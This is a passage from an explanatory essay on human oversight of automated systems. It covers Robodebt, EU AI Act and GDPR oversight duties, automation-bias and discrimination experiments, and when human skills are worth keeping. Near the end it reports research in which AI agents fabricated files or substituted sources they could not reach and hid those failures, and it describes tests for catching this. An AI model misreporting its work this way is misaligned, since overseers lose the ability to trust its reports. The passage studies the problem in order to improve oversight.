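Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and could produce a debt she did not owe. Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

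Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way would be unlawful. From 2017, tribunal members ruled in favour of individual recipients. The department did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method, and the scheme continued until late 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

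Restoring the human check would probably have prevented many of these debts, because an official with a payslip can see when someone worked. The payslip would have given the official better information than the system had, whereas many overseers see only the material the system has already used.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used to select job applicants, assess borrowers or help decide asylum claims. Article 14 mainly concerns a system's provider, the organisation that develops it or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

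- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias);
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

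Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation using a high-risk system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty would matter in a case like that of the UK border officers who noticed wrong records in Helios but could not correct them.

The requirement on automation bias offers limited protection because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still follow a wrong recommendation, as the experiments with warnings and training suggest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that putting the duty on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a software company can describe automation bias in its manual but does not decide how many cases a reviewer must close in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should regulate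 the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

Article 3 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition covers a system's providers and deployers and the people it affects. The duty in Article 4 is narrower. In its original form, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff, and others operating AI on their behalf, were sufficiently AI-literate. It did not require anyone to teach affected people, such as a woman with a police risk score, about the system.

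The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and changed the AI literacy duty. The European Commission had proposed that it and national governments only encourage organisations to promote AI literacy. The final law kept a duty on providers and deployers but lets them choose the measures.

| Duty | Original start date | Start date after the 2026 law |
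|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, in amended form |
| Oversight of high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Horizon and Robodebt would probably fall outside these rules even after 2028. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, such as an accounting program or a program that calculates average income. A government that wanted to prevent another Robodebt would need a law that applied whether or not the system counted as AI.

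### Automated decisions and the nominal human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, whether by AI or a simple calculation, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

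The word "solely" creates an obvious way around the rule. A lender whose software rejects applications could employ a clerk to click "confirm" on each rejection and then say that a person made the decision. Regulators do not accept this, as an opinion article from the World Economic Forum notes. They expect a reviewer to have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

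In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this rule to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule just by pointing to a human at the lender. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

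It is still hard to prove that human involvement is meaningful. A clerk who confirms 300 rejections an hour is clearly not reviewing them, but in less obvious cases neither review times nor the override rate is conclusive. A regulator would learn more by planting errors and checking whether the clerk catches them.

Article 22 also focuses on the moment of decision. People at the Post Office decided to prosecute, so it would have offered subpostmasters little protection even if it had existed then. Prosecutors with full authority to drop a case could still treat a false shortfall as proof of theft.

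### Whether overseers correct discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers also hope that human oversight will prevent discrimination. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or one that discriminated.

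The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still influenced those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

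One reason for the result may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Suppose a system recommends interviews for 60 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 equally qualified women. A recruiter who reviews five men and five women would on average see three men and two women recommended, which looks unremarkable. Someone who saw the results for all 200 candidates would find a gap so large that chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time. To catch this kind of error, an employer should have someone examine the totals, however careful its individual reviewers are.

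Overseers can also introduce bias. Albright (2019) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In an online experiment by Green and Chen (2019), members of the public who saw risk scores predicted higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Their predictions were also less accurate than the scores alone, and they could not judge how accurate the scores were.

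Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the second, they found that people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. They did not find this effect in the third, which tested 1,345 civil servants, but it took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so the officials may have been unusually alert to discrimination. They found no evidence in any of the experiments that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert, which suggests that replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have removed the problem.

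### Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms for important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are generally unable to do what these policies expect, such as recognising wrong outputs and correcting bias.
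3. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable.
4. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a system's failures to the people who operate it.

Green concludes that the burden should fall on institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using any algorithm for the decision in question and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve the plan.

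Experiments strongly support the second premise, but "unable" goes too far as a general claim. People who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved on its results when they worked with it, and a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists. The premise is more plausible when reviewers have no independent information, too little time, or less skill than the system.

Green's third premise is harder to test because it depends on what governments would do without an oversight rule. If an agency would otherwise abandon a bad system, the rule does harm by making the system acceptable. But if the agency would otherwise use the system with no human check, even weak oversight may be better than none. Robodebt is an example of the second case, because the government removed its officials' checks and continued without them.

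The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" is useful for the fourth premise. A human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, just as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Horizon is an extreme case. The subpostmasters had not chosen the software and could not inspect it, but they were held liable for its errors, and some went to prison.

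### What defenders of oversight say

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, people in automated systems may explain a decision to the person affected, treat that person with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. A reviewer who rarely improves a system's accuracy might still do some of these things well. But a law should specify which role the reviewer is meant to fill, because a person who is good at listening to complaints may have no way of finding a fault in the software.

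The best reason to keep a human involved is probably to let people contest decisions. Someone who has lost a benefit often has information that is missing from the system, and she needs an official who can listen and change the decision. The official does not have to find errors unaided among thousands of correct outputs, because the claimant points to the possible mistake. But appeals can correct only the decisions that people challenge. If 1,000 people receive a false debt and one in ten appeals successfully, 900 false debts remain. Robodebt also shows that an agency can lose individual cases without changing its method, so someone needs the power to suspend the whole system when appeals reveal a pattern of errors.

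Defenders of human oversight argue that a named official makes it harder for an agency to blame the computer. For Horizon, the managers and lawyers who knew about faults and had the power to stop prosecutions would be the ones with enough control to deserve the blame. Operation Olympos, the police investigation into possible crimes at the Post Office, is waiting for the inquiry's final report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

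Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, defends discretion on grounds of individual justice, the idea that officials should decide each case on its own merits. An algorithm applies patterns from other cases, so it may not account for a circumstance its designers never considered. In the data, a tenant who missed a rent payment because she was in hospital may look like any other late payer, but a person can recognise why the hospital stay matters. However, the Kentucky judges used discretion too, so an agency that allows it should require reasons for decisions and check those decisions for differences between groups. Green could also reply that an algorithm may be a poor choice for a decision that needs so much individual judgement.

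These replies are compatible with most of Green's proposal. An agency can be required both to let people appeal to a human and to show that its reviewers catch errors. Section 69 likewise put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to rely on the machine, but in practice a store detective's testimony could be enough to meet it. A law could avoid this weakness by requiring agencies to publish how well their own staff perform at their normal pace, including how many known errors they catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly reject.

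## When a human skill is worth the cost of keeping

An agency that has to show how many errors its staff catch must also keep them skilled enough to catch some, and that takes working time. If caseworkers spend an hour in every 20 deciding claims without the system, claimants wait longer for their money, and some skills may not be worth that delay.

### The case for letting skills go

People have handed many skills to machines and seem to have managed well. Few adults still do long division on paper, and drivers who once planned routes with a road atlas now follow a phone. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) apply this "calculator precedent" to medicine. They argue that calculators freed mathematicians for harder problems, and that AI will free physicians for complex procedures, for their patients and for supervising AI. *Extending Minds with Generative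 AI* (2025) makes the philosophical argument that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools. If so, it may be unfair to judge a driver by how well she navigates without her phone.

Practice also has a larger downside as systems improve. When a system does better work than a person, the cases the person handles alone come out worse on average. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored far higher on diagnostic cases than physicians with their usual resources. If that gap held in real clinics, a hospital that had its doctors diagnose without AI every Friday would give its Friday patients worse care.

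A superior machine may even improve human skill. Shin (2023) examined seven decades of decisions by professional players of the board game Go and found that superhuman AI may have improved them. According to Scientific American, the quality of their decisions had stayed roughly level for 66 years, then began to climb after the program AlphaGo beat leading professionals in 2016 and 2017.

These precedents are weaker than they first appear. Oettl and colleagues offer expert opinion, not measurements of how calculators affected people's arithmetic. They also say that validating AI systems will require deep medical knowledge and that never-skilling threatens medical education more than deskilling does. So even they do not think physicians can give up most of their expertise.

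Topete, He and colleagues (2024) say in *How is GPS used?* that there is little research on how using satellite navigation relates to finding one's way without it. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* describes an experiment in which people walked six routes. Those guided by GPS were worse at pointing back to the start and drawing the route than those who had first walked it with an experimenter. The GPS users had learned less about those routes, but this does not show that they had become worse navigators. Go players still play their matches without AI, so they practise the whole skill.

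Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will have time to adapt to AI agents, whose abilities change faster than researchers can study their effects on users. This is a good reason to give up skills slowly, but it does not show that anyone should keep them permanently. The precedents show that people can give up some skills, and an organisation needs a way to identify which ones.

### Four conditions for keeping a skill

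A retained skill works like insurance. It pays out only when the system lets people down, and only to the extent that a skilled person prevents harm that nobody else could have prevented. A skill is therefore worth considering as a safeguard if:

1. the system can fail, or someone can withdraw it;
2. only a person with the skill would notice the failure or cope with it;
3. the loss would be grave;
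4. people could not rebuild the skill in time.

All four conditions have to hold, at least to some degree. Copperplate handwriting, for example, takes months to learn, but when an office's printer breaks, having clerks who never learned it causes no important loss.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, reach a related result with a mathematical model. A firm decides how far to involve workers in a task that the AI does better than they do. If the workers cannot move to another employer, the value of their skill to the firm rises with how often the AI fails and does not depend on how well the AI performs when it works. A firm may therefore still need its experts' skill even if the AI outperforms all of them. The model assumes that everyone knows when the AI has failed, so it does not cover workers who must first notice the failure.

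The model also suggests that skill becomes harder to keep as failures become rarer. To stop a worker's skill from declining, the firm has to involve her in at least this share of the work:

*γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *γ* is how fast skill erodes without use and *φ* is how fast an involved worker learns. In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set *γ* at 0.3 and *φ* at 0.5. The worker then has to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Nobody measured these values, and other assumptions about learning can weaken the pattern. Still, the pattern agrees with Bainbridge's view that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

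The four conditions leave out some good reasons to keep a skill. One is enjoyment, which is why people play Go. Another is that some skills help people learn others, so a school may have to teach arithmetic that most of its pupils will later do on a calculator. The conditions also don't specify how many people need the skill. A firm of 200 accountants might need only five who can do the calculations by hand.

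### Calculators, navigation, endoscopy and programming

The table gives a rough judgement on seven skills.

| Skill | Can the system fail? | Is a skilled person needed? | Would the loss be grave? | Slow to rebuild? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division on paper | Rarely | No, another calculator will do | Seldom | No |
| Sensing that a result is far too large | Yes, through typing errors | Yes | Sometimes | Probably |
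| Reading a road map | Yes | No, drivers can ask or follow signs | Seldom | No |
| Navigating a ship by the stars | Yes | In mid-ocean, unless there is another backup | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting polyps unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if doctors lose the ability |
| Remembering programming commands | Yes | No, they are easy to look up | Seldom | No |
| Finding the fault in a program | Yes | Yes | Depends on the program | Yes |

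People who use a calculator can drop one part of a skill and still need another. Suppose a nurse must give 5 mg of a drug per kilogram to a patient who weighs 70 kg. If she types 50 instead of 5, the calculator shows 3,500 mg instead of 350. To catch this, she needs a sense of what a normal dose looks like, but she doesn't need to do the arithmetic by hand.

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, and later reinstated it. The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says the teaching stopped in 2006, while the Los Angeles Times (2015) puts the date at 1998. "The problem is, there's no backup," an Academy instructor says in Forces News' *Naval Academy Reinstates Star Navigation Amid Hack Fears*. The U.S. Naval Institute points out that an adversary can jam or manipulate GPS and electronic charts,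 though Arneson thinks ordinary causes such as electrical faults are more likely to disable them.

The Navy took years to restore its training in celestial navigation. It ended all fleet training in 2006, resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011 and expected to resume it for enlisted sailors in autumn 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Academy began teaching the subject again in 2015. Michigan Public (2016) describes an instructor asking a class of 20 midshipmen who had ever found their position by the stars. One half-heartedly raised her hand and another wavered. The slow return may reflect the low priority of the training as much as the difficulty of rebuilding it.

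The training the Academy restored was also modest. Arneson reports that its navigation course gained three hours on the subject, and that nearly 600 midshipmen were introduced to it during summer training at sea. Three hours will not teach someone to cross an ocean after the electronics fail. The course may still be useful if it keeps instructors and materials that the Navy could use to train proper navigators within months. But a ship that loses its electronics in mid-ocean needs a navigator that day, so the Navy would have to keep a few people fully trained or fit a backup system that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

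In endoscopy, doctors rarely have an urgent need to work without the software, because a hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy until the software is working again. Noticing what the software misses is a more important skill, because only the doctor watching the screen is likely to see a flat growth that it overlooks. This skill can take hundreds of supervised procedures to build, but it should take fairly little effort to keep, since doctors still search every bowel themselves.

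In programming, as in arithmetic, some skills are more worth keeping than others. Singh and colleagues report that AI now generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. An engineer who forgets the name of a command can look it up in a minute, but if she can no longer work out why a program gives wrong results, her approval means little. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with AI fell furthest behind on this kind of skill.

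### A break-even calculation

Suppose a hospital group faces a 2% chance each year that its scheduling system will fail in a way that costs £50 million. Staff who can still do the scheduling by hand would save 40% of that loss, or £20 million. Keeping their skill is then worth up to £400,000 a year (2% of £20 million). The group should pay for practice and training if they cost less than that, and otherwise let the skill lapse or find a cheaper backup.

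The answer depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well:

| Assumptions | Most worth spending per year |
|---|---|
| 2% chance of failure, skill saves 40% of the loss | £400,000 |
| 0.5% chance of failure, skill saves 10% | £25,000 |
| 5% chance of failure, skill saves 60% | £1.5 million |

Experience with the system helps only a little in estimating the yearly chance of a serious failure. Ten years without one would happen 82% of the time if that chance were 2%, and 60% of the time if it were 5%. The group can learn more about the share of the loss that its staff would prevent, because a drill can measure that.

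Averages can also mislead. Suppose half of all failures are small, costing £10 million each, and staff could save 70% of that. The other half are large, costing £90 million each, and staff could save only 10%. The average loss is still £50 million and the average share saved is still 40%. But staff would save £7 million in a small failure and £9 million in a large one, or £8 million on average, so their skill is worth only £160,000 a year. The group should ask whether its staff could cope with the worst failures before it relies on a single percentage.

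The value of keeping a skill also depends on how long it would take to rebuild. If the £50 million loss comes from a 50-week outage at £1 million a week, and new people could learn manual scheduling in two weeks, keeping trained staff saves 40% of the losses in those first two weeks only. That saving is £800,000, which justifies spending £16,000 a year.

### When many organisations depend on one system

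Now suppose ten such groups each face the same 2% risk. If their systems fail independently, the chance that two or more fail in the same year is only about 1.6%. By paying for one shared emergency team, the groups could prevent losses averaging nearly £4 million a year.

If all ten groups buy from the same supplier and one fault stops them all at once, the team can help only one group, so each needs its own skilled staff. The failure may also cost each group more, because groups cannot send patients to their neighbours. If the loss rose to £80 million, keeping the skill would be worth £640,000 a year to each group instead of £400,000.

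A company that lacks a skill can sometimes hire for it, as long as people elsewhere have kept it. According to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram ineffective AI tools. Some had worked at Ford before and others came from its suppliers. In a statement quoted by Motor1, Ford said the specialists came through "internal promotions or new talent", so it did not rehire all of them. One of its vice presidents said the company had given too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

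Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, and credits a culture change that emphasises human workers. It also kept its AI inspection cameras, which it calls very important, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the engineers contributed. Ford could hire these engineers because suppliers still employed them and former staff were willing to return. If the whole industry had stopped training engineers 20 years ago, Ford would have found few to hire.

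### Why firms train too few juniors

Each firm has a reason to leave the training to others. Suppose two law firms can each train a junior for £60,000. Once trained, she will bring in £100,000 more than she costs, but she is as likely to join the rival as to stay, so each firm expects half of that benefit. A firm's expected result depends on what both firms do:

| | Rival trains a junior | Rival does not |
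|---|---|---|
| Firm trains a junior | Gains £40,000 | Loses £10,000 |
| Firm does not | Gains £50,000 | Gains nothing |

A firm is £10,000 better off not training, whatever its rival does. So both firms skip the training and gain nothing, although each would have gained £40,000 if both had trained.

Singh and colleagues trace the underlying problem to the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1962 that a firm cannot recover the cost of teaching skills that any employer can use, because rivals will bid up the worker's wage once she has them. Becker concluded that trainees would pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn.

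*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) explains how automation can reduce the training that experts give novices. The novices in the model have no savings and cannot borrow, because no lender can repossess a skill. They can only get training from an expert by doing her routine work in return, and automation makes that work less valuable. Output rises immediately, but later growth can fall.

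This can happen even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. When the best experts automate routine work, some of the juniors they would have hired go to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker mentors. Automation could have the opposite effect if it saves the best experts enough supervision time to take on more juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on who juniors end up working with. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) also warns that firms that cut junior roles reduce the later supply of experts, but concedes that the findings on weaker hiring do not isolate junior software jobs.

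Singh and colleagues show that competition does not always reduce training, because firms that cannot compete on pay may instead offer jobs that build skill. But in their model this favours workers whose skill is already close to the AI's level, so beginners may gain little. In another of their examples, only one of two identical firms builds skill, and the firm that leaves the training to its rival earns more (7.732 against 7.465, in invented units). The difference is under 4%, but it shows how a firm can profit from neglecting its juniors.

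A levy could make training the better choice for each law firm, whatever its rival did. Each firm would pay £11,000 into a fund and get it back only by training a junior. Both firms would then train, recover the levy and gain £40,000 each. A regulator or professional body could achieve much the same by requiring every firm to train juniors, since no competitor could then save money by refusing. Either scheme should test what trainees can do without AI, or firms may qualify with courses that teach very little.

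Governments have the strongest reason to pay to preserve a skill when the public would bear most of the loss if it disappeared. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence, and proposes that they also fund "flight simulators for work", in which experts stay in practice on artificial emergencies. Simulators would help experienced people more than beginners, who also need someone to learn from.

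### Systems that experts cannot check

Paying to keep expertise makes less sense if experts can no longer judge what a system produces. A Go professional who sees a strange move from a program that beats everyone may be unable to tell whether it is brilliant or a mistake. Following such a program may be reasonable, but an organisation that does so needs another way to find the program's errors.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A manager who could never draw up the best rota for 300 nurses can still confirm that nobody is working in two wards at once. Formal proof checking applies the same idea to mathematics and software. A person states a claim in a precise logical language, an AI system supplies a proof, and a small, separate program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. Nobody has to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it, because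 an invalid step will fail the check.

A proof checker can confirm only the claim it is given. Suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time would pass. She should also have required the output to contain every item from the input, but the checker cannot detect that omission. Formal checking replaces the skill of following the proof, but someone still has to know the task well enough to state what counts as a correct result. It is unclear whether people can learn to do that without ever having done the task themselves. Many decisions, such as whether a tenant who missed her rent deserves more time, also have no formal statement to prove.

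Organisations can also compare a system's predictions with what happens. This works well for tomorrow's hospital admissions and badly for disasters that occur once in 50 years.

Another option is to have one AI system check another. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that the two may make the same errors, and that a generation without independent expertise would have no way to find out. An AI agent may also hide its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents fabricated files or replaced sources they could not reach. They suggest comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions, or deleting a file and asking the agent to summarise it, to see whether it reports the problem. These tests need little expertise, but an agent that passes them can still get a diagnosis wrong.

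None of these methods can do the system's work when the system is off. A hospital with a provably correct dosing program would still need someone to choose doses during a power cut. That person would not have to match the program, since a safe dose may prevent most of the harm even if it isn't the best one.
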